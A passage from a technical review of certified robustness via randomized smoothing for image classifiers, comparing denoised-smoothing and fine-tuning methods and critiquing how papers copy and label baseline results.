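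A classifier trained on clean images has not seen these errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues call the mismatch a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs have changed while the task has not. The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on denoised training images while keeping the denoiser fixed. With φ for the classifier's weights, the loss is

minimize over φ the average of −log f_φ(x̂(ε))_y, where ε ~ N(0, I).

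This is noise augmentation with denoised images in place of noisy ones, and the same justification from Jensen's inequality applies.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two classifiers and one denoiser. The Wide-ResNet has 36 million parameters and was trained only on CIFAR-10. The ViT has 87 million parameters and was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger dataset related to ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy in percent over the full test set, using the best noise level for each radius.

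| Classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, frozen | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT, frozen | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Fine-tuning added 6 to 10 points for the Wide-ResNet and about 3 for the ViT. With both classifiers frozen, the ViT led by 5 to 7 points. After fine-tuning, it led by 2.6 points at radius 0.25 and had no lead at radii 0.75 and 1.0. The classifiers differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining data, so the table cannot isolate the effect of ImageNet-21k. The results do suggest that pretraining on more data matters most when the classifier has not been trained on denoised images, and that brief fine-tuning on such images largely makes up for having less pretraining data.

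### Choosing which denoised images to learn from

At high noise levels, the denoiser sometimes produces an image of the wrong thing, which researchers call hallucination. Fine-tuning on such an image teaches the classifier to give it a label that no longer fits. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude these images in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. Their method, FT-CADIS, makes noisy copies of each training image (four on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet), denoises them and computes the cross-entropy loss only on those that the current classifier labels correctly. If there are none, it uses the copy with the highest score for the correct class, because otherwise early training would stall.

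FT-CADIS adds an adversarial loss term for training images whose M copies all qualify. It searches within a small distance of each denoised copy for the image whose prediction differs most from the average prediction over the copies, then trains on the worst case found. Raising the term's weight, λ, generally increases certified accuracy at large radii and lowers accuracy on unperturbed images.

A wrong label is an imperfect sign of hallucination, because the classifier may mislabel a denoised image that still clearly shows its original class, only because of the shift that fine-tuning is meant to correct. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore repeat the selection at every training step, as the classifier improves. At σ = 1.0 and radius 1.0, certified accuracy was 32.4 percent with repeated selection and 27.3 percent when they kept the pretrained classifier's selection throughout.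 Repeating the selection also lets more images qualify for the adversarial term, so the gain may not come from better detection of hallucinations.

Their ablation helps separate the effects of the method's two parts. It uses 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 1.0, and the figures are again certified accuracies in percent.

| Fine-tuning loss | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
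| Plain cross-entropy on all denoised images | 54.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 17.3 |
| Cross-entropy on all images, plus the adversarial term | 52.4 | 40.4 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| Cross-entropy on selected images, plus the adversarial term (FT-CADIS) | 48.1 | 40.6 | 32.5 | 23.7 |
| FT-CADIS with the adversarial term applied to every image | 11.2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

The adversarial term added 3.1 points at radius 1.0, most of the gain there. Selecting images for the cross-entropy loss added another 1.3 points at that radius but lost 4.3 points at radius 0. Selection matters much more for the adversarial term. When Jang and colleagues applied that term to every image, training collapsed, and the constant 10 percent in the last row is what a network would score by giving nearly every image the same class.

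For the main CIFAR-10 experiment, Jang and colleagues used the same type of ViT, the same denoiser and the same certification budget as Carlini and colleagues. FT-CADIS certified 80.3, 68.4, 54.5 and 39.9 percent at the four radii from 0.25 to 1.0, which is 1.0, 2.9, 5.8 and 4.4 points above Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT. At radius 0 with σ = 0.25, its accuracy was lower, at 88.7 percent compared with 91.2. The setups are similar, but the results come from separate papers. Jang and colleagues describe a tuned schedule of up to 20 epochs, while Carlini and colleagues say only that theirs was minimal.

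On ImageNet, FT-CADIS reached a certified accuracy of 60.1 percent at radius 1.0 and 39.4 percent at radius 2.0, compared with 54.3 and 29.5 percent for Carlini and colleagues' BEiT-large, which was not fine-tuned on denoised images. For FT-CADIS, Jang and colleagues used a smaller ViT trained on two billion image–text pairs before ImageNet, so their gain reflects both a different pretrained network and fine-tuning. They updated only 0.9 million parameters, about 1 percent of the classifier, through LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. At σ = 0.5, this gave an average certified radius of 1.001. Updating every weight gave 1.013 but took a third more GPU time.

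### Searching for the noise that does the most harm

Hedayatnia and colleagues also train on difficult cases, but they look for them in the noise. Their objective replaces the average over ε with a maximum:

minimize over φ the average of max over ε of −log f_φ(x̂(ε))_y.

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly, so the method approximates it. It adds random noise to an image, denoises and classifies the result, then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise by backpropagating through the classifier and the denoiser. It moves every noise value a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, denoises the image again and trains the classifier on the result. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments use a single step of this kind.

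The search is closely related to SmoothAdv, which moves the image before adding noise. Changing the noise by Δ gives x + σ(ε + Δ), which equals (x + σΔ) + σε. In effect, the method runs a SmoothAdv attack with one noisy copy on the denoiser and classifier together. The attack is strong. At σ = 0.5, changing the noise by 0.1 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values is equivalent to moving the image by about 2.8, while the largest radius certifiable with the paper's settings at that noise level is about 1.6.

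The experiments compared a pretrained classifier when frozen, after plain fine-tuning, and after adversarial fine-tuning. The CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-110, and the ImageNet classifier was a BEiT-v2 transformer with 87 million parameters. Certified accuracies are in percent.

| Dataset and radius | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Adversarially fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61.4 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
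| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 30.6 | 48.8 | 54.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 23.0 | 42.8 | 46.6 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 62 | 68 | 74 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 54 | 59 | 64 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 30 | 39 | 40 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 13 | 22 | 29 |

At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning added 19.8 points and the adversarial search added 3.8 more. On ImageNet, each added 5 points. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 images but only 100 ImageNet images, with N = 10,000, so each 5-point gain is a net change of five images and could easily be sampling error. The large gain from plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 is much less likely to be sampling error.

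Their results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, give a rough idea of how much such figures vary between runs. One version of the method limits the total change in each noise value to 0.1, and another has no limit. Both take one step of 0.1, so if the limit applies to each value separately, as the published algorithm indicates, it never takes effect and the two versions are the same. Their certified accuracies still differ by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The unlimited version beats plain fine-tuning by 0.6 to 1.6 points, which is not much larger than that difference.

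Hedayatnia and colleagues' frozen baseline on CIFAR-10 looks weak. They report 62.0 percent at radius 0 and 23.0 percent at radius 1.0. Jang and colleagues also certified a frozen ResNet-110 behind the same diffusion model at σ = 0.5, and it reached 75.0 and 30.9 percent. Hedayatnia and colleagues' smaller N has little effect at radius 0, and the 13-point gap there is too wide to be sampling error, so the two classifiers probably differed in their original training. A weaker start leaves more room for fine-tuning to help. FT-CADIS added 7.4 points to Jang and colleagues' ResNet-110 at radius 1.0, well short of 19.8 points.

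The fine-tuned results are also hard to reconcile across studies. Hedayatnia and colleagues' small ResNet-110 reached 42.8 percent certified accuracy at radius 1.0 after plain fine-tuning, while Carlini and colleagues' much larger Wide-ResNet and ViT reached 36.4 and 35.5 percent. Longer training might explain the smaller network's higher accuracy, but Hedayatnia and colleagues do not give the number of epochs or the learning rate.

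Only the rows for diffusion denoised smoothing and for their own method appear to be new measurements. The other six rows in their CIFAR-10 table, which include noise augmentation, SmoothAdv (the version that used extra data) and the original denoised smoothing, exactly match those in Carlini and colleagues' table. Their printed formula for average certified radius counts misclassified images as zero, but the reported values fit an average over correctly classified images only. For example, the frozen CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy curve at σ = 0.25 implies an average of about 0.41 over all images, but they report 0.524.

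### What sharing a denoiser controls for

The three classifiers in Hedayatnia and colleagues' experiment share a denoiser, an architecture, starting weights and a certification procedure, so the denoiser's size, quality and training data cannot explain why the fine-tuned classifiers did better than the frozen one. The same holds within each pair of rows in Carlini and colleagues' experiment. This is good evidence that a classifier should train on the images it will receive during certification.

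These comparisons are not evidence that pretraining beats training from scratch, because every classifier in them starts from weights trained on clean images. None of the three fine-tuning studies includes a classifier that starts from random weights and trains only on denoised images, using as much computation as the pretrained classifier's pretraining and fine-tuning combined. If such a classifier did equally well, the pretrained weights would save time for anyone who can download them but would not improve certified accuracy. The noise-trained networks from earlier papers are not a substitute for this classifier, because they lack the denoiser as well as the pretraining.

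Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, asked whether a diffusion model also helps classifiers already trained for robustness under smoothing. They denoised the image, then applied a further, local smoothing step, and reported 53.0 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, against a previous best of 36.0 percent. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the denoiser either, because the method also adds the smoothing step.

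A classifier trained from scratch, which these experiments lack, would still depend on pretraining because the denoiser is itself pretrained. The CIFAR-10 diffusion model has 50 million parameters and was trained only on CIFAR-10, so Carlini and colleagues' Wide-ResNet experiment used no outside images, though training the denoiser still adds computation. The ImageNet diffusion model has 552 million parameters, more than any of the classifiers behind it, and Carlini and colleagues do not state what data it was trained on.

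## Comparisons that copy baseline results from earlier papers

In most published tables of certified accuracy, the authors measure their own method and copy the other rows from earlier papers. Carlini and colleagues did this openly when they introduced the diffusion denoiser. For each earlier method, they listed the best result its authors had reported across three noise levels, and marked which methods used extra data and which used off-the-shelf networks. Later authors reused many of these rows, sometimes without the marks.

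A baseline result copied from an earlier paper depends on that paper's network, training data, training schedule and certification settings. The gap between the copied result and a new one combines the effects of all these choices. Two 2024 papers on parameter-efficient fine-tuning report CIFAR-10 results that in some cases exceed the copied baselines by more than 50 percentage points.

### Fine-tuning a small part of a large network

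*Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024) trained a pretrained vision transformer directly on noisy images, without a denoiser. Its CIFAR-10 network was a ViT-B/16 with 86.6 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The paper used the usual noise-augmentation loss and varied which parameters it updated.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning freezes almost all of a network and trains a small number of added parameters. One version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds a trainable correction to some of the weight matrices. If a frozen matrix W₀ has d rows and k columns, the layer computes

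h = W₀x + BAx,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. The rank r is much smaller than d and k, so A and B together contain far fewer numbers than W₀. In a ViT-B/16, each matrix that LoRA modifies is 768 × 768, with 589,824 entries. At Fu and Wang's rank of 2, A and B have 3,072 between them. LoRA modifies two such matrices in each of 12 layers, which makes 73,728 trainable parameters. The 10-class output layer adds 7,690, and the total matches the 0.081 million that Fu and Wang report.

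Prompt-tuning keeps the weight matrices fixed and inserts trainable vectors into the sequence of image patches that each layer processes. Fu and Wang used 100 vectors per layer, for a total of 0.929 million trainable parameters including the output layer. Adapters are small modules inside each layer that compress the features to a few dimensions, apply a nonlinear function, expand the result and add it to the original features. Fu and Wang's adapters had 3.387 million parameters.

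Fu and Wang's main result is that LoRA certified 98.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 61.0 percent for Cohen and colleagues' original version of noise augmentation. The table below gives the certified accuracies, in percent, for Fu and Wang's four methods and two of the 13 copied rows, under the original column headings.

| Method | Trained parameters | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1.00 |
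|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.081M | 98.2 | 97.4 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| Prompt-tuning | 0.929M | 96.6 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 87.4 |
| Adapters | 3.387M | 93.6 | 92.6 | 87.8 | 82.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.6M | 94.0 | 88.8 | 86.6 | 83.6 |
| Noise augmentation (copied) | – | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Diffusion denoiser, frozen ViT (copied) | – | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

### Radii under noise-level headings

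The σ headings in Fu and Wang's table are wrong for the copied rows. The 61, 43, 32 and 22 percent for noise augmentation are certified accuracies at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), Carlini and colleagues (2022) and Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) all list them by radius. Fu and Wang list SmoothAdv's 74.9 percent under σ = 0.25, but Qiu and colleagues treat it as a result for radius 0.25. The ImageNet columns have the same problem. They show 49 percent under σ = 0.50, but Cohen and colleagues define that figure as accuracy for perturbations shorter than 127/255, a radius of about 0.5.

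Carlini and colleagues' detailed results show that a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 produced the first three entries in the diffusion row, and one with σ = 0.5 produced the fourth.

The new rows are harder to interpret. Fu and Wang describe the entries as certified accuracies at different noise magnitudes, so the headings may be correct for their own methods. But they do not give a radius, and a network smoothed at σ = 0.25 has a different certified accuracy at every radius up to nearly 1.

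The unstated radius may be 0, and a separate experiment gives some support for this. Fu and Wang adapt a network whose weights are inaccessible by learning a pattern to add to the input image. They report a certified accuracy of 0.83 at σ = 0.25, again without a radius, and say the method nearly matches the diffusion denoiser at small radii and beats it above 0.4. Carlini and colleagues' frozen ViT scored 88.1 percent at radius 0 and 76.7 percent at radius 0.25, so 0.83 fits radius 0 better.

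If the new entries in the main table are also for radius 0, their counterparts are the baselines' accuracies at radius 0 with the same noise:

| Noise level σ | LoRA | Noise augmentation, as copied | Noise augmentation, radius 0 | Diffusion denoiser, as copied | Diffusion denoiser, radius 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 61.0% | 77% | 76.7% | 88.1% |
| 0.50 | 97.4% | 43.0% | 66% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
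| 1.00 | 94.6% | 22.0% | 47% | 32.1% | 49.5% |

On this reading, LoRA's lead over the diffusion denoiser at σ = 0.25 falls from 21.5 to 10.1 points. The ViT that Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned on denoised images scored 91.2 percent, only 7.0 points below LoRA. Fu and Wang omit that result, although it is the closest earlier match to their own, with the same architecture, the same pretraining dataset and a classifier fine-tuned for smoothing.

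At σ = 1.00, LoRA would still lead the diffusion denoiser by 45 points. Neither wrong column headings nor network size can explain that gap, since both methods use the same type of ViT. The order of enlarging the images and adding noise might explain it. This type of ViT normally takes 224 × 224 images, seven times the width of a CIFAR-10 image. Adding noise after enlargement makes classification much easier, because the network can average the noise over about 49 copies of each original pixel. Carlini and colleagues report their radii for 32 × 32 images.

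Fu and Wang do not state the certification radius or whether they added noise before or after enlarging the images. Their figures may be correct for the procedure they used, but without these details readers cannot tell how much of the lead would remain under the procedure used for the copied baselines.

Copying also caused smaller problems. Fu and Wang list SmoothAdv twice but drop the mark showing that one version used extra data. Three of their four CIFAR-10 entries for SmoothMix are actually results for another method, Boosting. This mistake raises SmoothMix's figures by 1.6 to 4.7 points, so it does not favor Fu and Wang's own method.

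### Certified accuracy above clean accuracy

Fu and Wang's table also lists clean accuracy in parentheses beside each new result. In 14 of the 24 new entries for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, certified accuracy is higher than clean accuracy, which is possible only under some definitions of clean accuracy.

In the rows that report Carlini and colleagues' own results, the figure in parentheses is the smoothed classifier's accuracy at radius 0. Every image that counts toward certified accuracy at a positive radius also counts at radius 0, so if both figures come from the same certification run, the certified accuracy at a positive radius cannot be higher than the figure in parentheses.

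Clean accuracy can also mean the base network's accuracy on images without noise. The smoothing theorem does not make this an upper bound on certified accuracy, because the certificate depends only on noisy copies of each image. A network fine-tuned only on noisy images may classify them better than clean ones, and its certified accuracy may then exceed its clean accuracy.

This second meaning could explain the small differences on CIFAR-10, such as 98.2 against 97.0 percent for LoRA. The differences are much larger on ImageNet, where Fu and Wang report 61.08 percent certified accuracy and 3.9 percent clean accuracy for LoRA at σ = 0.50, and 39.0 and 1.0 percent at σ = 1.00. Under this meaning, the fine-tuned network would have lost almost all its ability to classify ordinary photographs. That is mathematically possible, but the prompt-tuned network kept 53.9 percent clean accuracy at σ =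 0.50. Fu and Wang do not comment on the difference.

### Comparisons that keep the network fixed

Fu and Wang's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning does not depend on copied results. Both start from the same ViT and train on the same kind of noisy images. On CIFAR-10, LoRA led by 4.2, 8.6, 8.4 and 11.0 points across the four columns. Every new CIFAR-10 entry is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that they certified 500 test images. Sampling error on 500 images would rarely produce gaps this large, so training 0.1 percent of the parameters was enough for this network. Changing the LoRA rank or the number of prompt vectors made little difference, and a rank of 1 still gave high certified accuracy.

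The result is weaker evidence that full fine-tuning is inherently worse, because full fine-tuning can need a different learning rate from LoRA and the main text gives no learning rates or training lengths. On ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored slightly higher than LoRA at σ = 0.50 (62.36 percent against 61.08 percent) but lower at σ = 1.00 (34.7 percent against 39.0 percent). Jang and colleagues, who fine-tuned behind a diffusion denoiser, also found little difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on ImageNet.

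Fu and Wang also compared fine-tuning with denoising for the same ViT. At every noise level they tested, prompt-tuned ViTs classified noisy images more accurately than frozen ViTs whose inputs were first cleaned by a convolutional denoiser. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning also gave better certified results on CIFAR-10 than this denoiser and a newer transformer-based one. These comparisons favor adapting the ViT to noise over using either denoiser. The main CIFAR-10 comparison includes the stronger diffusion denoiser only as a row of results copied from an earlier paper.

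The two results in the headline comparison, 98.2 and 61.0 percent, come from almost entirely different setups. Fu and Wang's ViT is about 50 times as large as Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-110 and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so the gap includes any benefit from a larger network and more data. Fu and Wang do not report results for a ViT trained on noisy images from random weights, which would have shown how much the pretrained weights contributed.

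On ImageNet the copied diffusion result remains ahead of LoRA, at 71.1 percent against about 61 percent in the first column and 54.3 against 39.0 percent in the second. If Fu and Wang's figures are for radius 0, the matching diffusion figures are 77.1 and 60.0 percent, and the lead is even larger. In Fu and Wang's ImageNet curves, however, the diffusion denoiser is only slightly ahead of LoRA. They attribute its lead to its strength on high-resolution images, but the copied result also uses a larger classifier, BEiT-large, so we can't tell from it how much of the lead comes from the denoiser.

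They also claim that LoRA, adapters and prompt-tuning train 1,000 times fewer parameters than a diffusion denoiser and 10 times fewer than the convolutional one. Their own counts give ratios of about 650 and 7 for LoRA, while adapters and prompt-tuning train more parameters than the convolutional denoiser's 0.558 million. Carlini and colleagues downloaded their diffusion model, so they trained none of its parameters. A method without a denoiser saves computation more clearly during certification, because it does not run a second large network on every noisy copy.

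### Certifying Adapters

In *Certifying Adapters*, Deng, Hong and colleagues (2024) used a related method. They froze a pretrained feature extractor, added the output of a trainable adapter to the extractor's features and passed the sum to a linear output layer. For a ViT, the adapter was a rank-4 LoRA module. They also took their baselines from earlier studies, but labeled the main comparisons by radius.

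Their ViT-B/16 certified 97.1, 96.0, 94.6 and 92.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The copied results for Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B/16 are 18 to 57 points lower. A separate table, arranged by noise level, lists 98.20, 97.88 and 96.83 percent for Deng and colleagues' ViT at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, but doesn't state a radius. Fu and Wang's LoRA results are close to both sets, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison what their columns mean.

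The two networks in the ViT comparison are about the same size, which makes the 57-point gap at radius 1.0 more surprising. Deng and colleagues also do not state whether they added noise before or after enlarging the images. In their tests with mismatched noise, an adapter trained at σ = 0.25 still scored 81.75 percent on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, but only 0.23 percent on ImageNet, which suggests that the noise had an unusually weak effect on CIFAR-10. Adding noise after enlargement could produce this pattern, although ImageNet's 1,000 classes also make its task harder.

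The large lead disappears on ImageNet. Deng and colleagues' ViT-B was 2.2 points ahead of Wu and colleagues' denoising masked autoencoder at radius 0.5, but 1.2 to 4.3 points behind at the four larger radii listed. Both networks have about 87 million parameters. Deng and colleagues certified 500 images, so sampling error could explain most of these differences.

They also report large gains on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, which normally takes 32 × 32 images, so enlarging the images may not explain every surprising result. Starting from Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained network, they raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 23.0 to 62.0 percent. The adapter in this experiment consists of the convolutional layers of a ResNet-18, which have about 11 million parameters, more than six times as many as the ResNet-110. Training a ResNet-18 alone on the same noisy images would have shown whether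 the pretrained ResNet-110 contributed anything. Size alone probably doesn't explain such a large gain, though, since the 36-million-parameter Wide-ResNet that Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned reached only 36.4 percent certified accuracy at this radius.

Deng and colleagues use the same method name for baselines with different networks. At radius 0.25, they list diffusion denoised smoothing at 62.0 percent in the ResNet-110 table and 76.7 percent in the ViT table. Carlini and colleagues published the ViT result but none for a ResNet-110, so the 62.0 percent must come from a later run. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, a noise augmentation baseline credited to Cohen and colleagues reaches 70.2 percent with a pretrained ViT-L, whereas Cohen and colleagues' own ResNet-50 certified 49 percent. Deng and colleagues' ViT-L reached 75.4 percent, which is about 5 points above the ViT-L baseline and 26 points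 above the original ResNet-50.

### A table from 2025

Hedayatnia and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using their own ResNet-110 for the diffusion denoised smoothing rows. But the caption describes the values as those reported in the respective papers, and the rows are attributed to Carlini and colleagues. A reader could easily mistake the frozen network's 61.4 percent at radius 0.25 for the published result, which was 76.7 percent with a ViT.

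The substitution affects their account of earlier work. They write that frozen diffusion denoised smoothing is 21.3 points behind the best competing method at radius 0.75 and 16.6 points behind at radius 1.0. With the published ViT, the gaps are 6.6 and 7.5 points. The competing method is SmoothAdv with extra data, but they do not indicate this in their table.

Hedayatnia and colleagues also describe their 54.6 percent at radius 0.75 as the state of the art, but they do not list the 54.5 percent that Jang and colleagues had reached the year before with a larger ViT. The two figures are effectively tied, given Hedayatnia and colleagues' sample of 500 images. At radius 1.0, their 46.6 percent is clearly above Jang and colleagues' 39.9 percent.

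Hedayatnia and colleagues' certification budget was also smaller than the one used for several of the copied results. Other authors point out such mismatches. Jang and colleagues note where the certification budgets differ on ImageNet, and their table marks whether each method trains the classifier, the denoiser or only a small part of the classifier. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024), which uses a diffusion model as the classifier, includes a warning that its budget, a tenth of the baselines', may put it at a disadvantage.

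### Why authors copy results

Rerunning every baseline would take a lot of compute. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second through their diffusion model and ViT on one A100 GPU. At that rate, certifying the full test set with 100,000 noisy copies per image takes 14 days for a single noise level. Smoothing without a denoiser is faster, but the networks may also need retraining. Deng and colleagues note that training a large network on ImageNet usually takes several days on an A100, and that conventional noise training needs a separate network for each noise level.

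The computation required is a good reason not to rerun all 13 baselines, but a weaker reason to leave out the closest one, since certifying 500 images at the same rate takes about 17 hours per noise level.

Copied tables can also be useful to someone who needs a certified classifier and only wants the best one available, whether its accuracy comes from the fine-tuning method or the pretrained weights. Carlini and colleagues make a related case for off-the-shelf networks, which let certified defenses benefit from training that others have already done. For that user, comparing a small ResNet with a large pretrained ViT is reasonable, provided that the radii are the same and refer to changes in the same image. The copied rows in Fu and Wang's table meet that condition among themselves, but it is unknown whether the new rows do.

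## How training data, model size and schedule affect the comparison

Most of the from-scratch results in those copied tables come from the same two networks, trained on nearly the same schedule. A fine-tuned network usually differs from that setup in several ways, including its pretrained weights. Researchers have measured the effects of some of the other differences, but the effect of from-scratch training length, which may matter most, is largely unexplored.

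### The standard recipe and a typical fine-tuned network

On CIFAR-10, the standard from-scratch network is a ResNet-110 trained for 150 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold after epoch 50 and again after epoch 100. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trains for 90 epochs, with the same tenfold cuts after epochs 30 and 60.

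Cohen and colleagues introduced these two networks as baselines and trained them on randomly cropped and flipped images with added noise. The ImageNet network took about three days on four GPUs. Their description of the experiments gives no epoch counts or learning rates, and later papers made the schedules above the convention. Published training times reflect this convention. For example, in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati timed one of the stronger from-scratch methods on a ResNet-110 at 456 seconds per epoch and 18.98 hours in total, which works out to 150 epochs.

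The CIFAR-10 classifier in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) is a typical fine-tuned network. The method picks a separate noise level for each image, but the classifier is the off-the-shelf ViT that Carlini and colleagues had applied to the output of a diffusion denoiser.

| | From scratch | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | ResNet-110, 1.7 million parameters | ViT, 87 million parameters |
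| Denoiser | None | Diffusion model, 50 million parameters |
| Classifier's earlier training data | None | ImageNet-21k |
| Usual input size | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224, after enlargement |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold twice | 0.00002 |
| Epochs on CIFAR-10 | 150 | 15 |
| Noisy copies per image in each epoch | 1 | 1 |

AdamW is a variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Jang and colleagues' FT-CADIS, which uses four noisy copies of each image, would change the last row as well.

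### Training data and image size

The best evidence on extra data is still a 2019 experiment in which adding 500,000 unlabeled images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 about as much as ImageNet pretraining did. A network trained from scratch on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images is therefore at a disadvantage because it has less data, regardless of its starting weights.

Fine-tuning can use very little data. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a BEiT classifier for one epoch on a random 2 percent of the training set, or about 25,600 images. They left the component that chooses the noise level unchanged, so the change in accuracy can be attributed to fine-tuning. Certified accuracy rose from 54.6 to 60.6 percent at radius 0.5 and from 40.4 to 48.0 percent at radius 1.0. The standard ResNet-50 processes 115 million noisy images over its 90 epochs, 4,500 times as many as this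 fine-tuning used. But the BEiT classifier could already recognize the 1,000 classes and only had to adapt to denoised images, so counting the fine-tuning images alone greatly understates the data the method needs.

The same certified radius can mean different things at different image sizes. Cohen and colleagues proved that any smoothed classifier for small images can be turned into one for images of twice the width and height, with twice the certified radius. The new classifier averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels and passes the smaller image to the old classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so noise of 2σ on the large image becomes noise of σ on the small one. The vote shares stay the same, so doubling the noise level doubles the radius.

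The same arithmetic applies to a CIFAR-10 image enlarged to 224 × 224. If enlargement repeats each pixel 49 times, a change of length r in the original becomes a change of length 7r. A radius of 1.0 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to a radius of only about 0.14 on the original. Adding the noise before enlargement makes the radius refer to the 32 × 32 image again.

### Network size

Vaishnavi and colleagues trained small and large residual networks from scratch with SmoothAdv, MACER and SmoothMix. MACER adds a loss term that rewards a larger approximate radius, and SmoothMix trains on blends of each image with an adversarially changed version of it. The table gives the average certified radius at σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 on ImageNet.

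| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv | 0.531 | 0.547 | 0.684 | 0.820 |
| MACER | 0.507 | 0.531 | 0.574 | 0.653 |
| SmoothMix | 0.522 | 0.550 | 0.653 | 0.799 |

On CIFAR-10, the larger network improved the average certified radius by only 3 to 5 percent. The choice of method mattered about as much, since a ResNet-20 trained with SmoothAdv matched a ResNet-110 trained with MACER. On ImageNet, the larger network gained 14 to 22 percent, so comparing a large fine-tuned classifier with a small baseline is a more serious problem there.

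The networks in these experiments are smaller than the ViTs in most fine-tuning papers, and the small gain from ResNet-20 to ResNet-110 is a poor guide to the effect of a further fiftyfold increase in size. Size is also hard to separate from pretraining, because vision transformers usually need a lot of data. A ViT trained from random weights on 50,000 images might certify fewer images than a ResNet would, but that would only show that pretraining makes the ViT usable on a small dataset, not that it helps every network. A study would need a from-scratch ViT to measure the benefit of pretraining for that architecture, and a well-tuned residual network to measure what training from scratch can achieve.

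### Epochs and noisy copies

Epoch counts are a poor measure of training when methods use different numbers of noisy copies per image. FT-CADIS trains for up to 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 150 in the standard recipe. Because it uses four noisy copies of each image, it processes up to 4 million noisy images, compared with 7.5 million in the standard recipe. Its adversarial term also requires further passes through the network.

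Some from-scratch methods take far longer to train than plain noise augmentation. Vaishnavi and colleagues found that, on a ResNet-110, SmoothMix took 5 times as long as ordinary training without noise, MACER 21 times and SmoothAdv 46 times. SmoothAdv and MACER gain accuracy partly by using much more computation per image, so a table that lists only epochs leaves out a large advantage they have over noise augmentation.

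Training on more noisy copies of each image doesn't guarantee a better result. Vaishnavi and colleagues note that consistency regularization, which penalizes a network for giving different predictions on noisy copies of the same image, outperformed MACER and SmoothAdv using only two copies. Its training time grows in proportion to the number of copies. Because the methods also use different losses, we can't infer from this comparison what a third or fourth copy would add.

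### Training from scratch for longer

A pretrained network starts fine-tuning with useful features, while a randomly initialized one has to learn them. If both train for the same short period, the pretrained network may perform better only because the other has not finished learning. The standard recipe trains the from-scratch network for longer, but its 150 epochs are a convention, and further training might still improve the result.

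He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, examined this problem in object detection, where a network must locate and label the objects in a photograph. Researchers had usually started their detectors from weights pretrained on ImageNet. He and colleagues started from random weights, using normalization methods that work well from a random start. They kept the settings that others had tuned for fine-tuning but trained for much longer. With enough training, these detectors were as accurate as the pretrained ones. Pretraining sped up early learning but did not necessarily improve final accuracy.

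The result held with a tenth of the training images, but pretraining was clearly better with only 1,000 images. Detection images usually contain several labeled objects, so each one provides more training signal than a CIFAR-10 image, which has a single label. This makes it hard to say where CIFAR-10 falls between the two cases.

Which stage of the schedule they lengthened also matters. They extended the first stage, which has a high learning rate, and kept the final low-rate stages the same length. Adding 150 epochs to the end of the standard smoothing recipe would be a much weaker test, because by then the learning rate has fallen to 0.001 and the weights barely change. For the same reason, a longer schedule could still help even if the training loss has leveled off.

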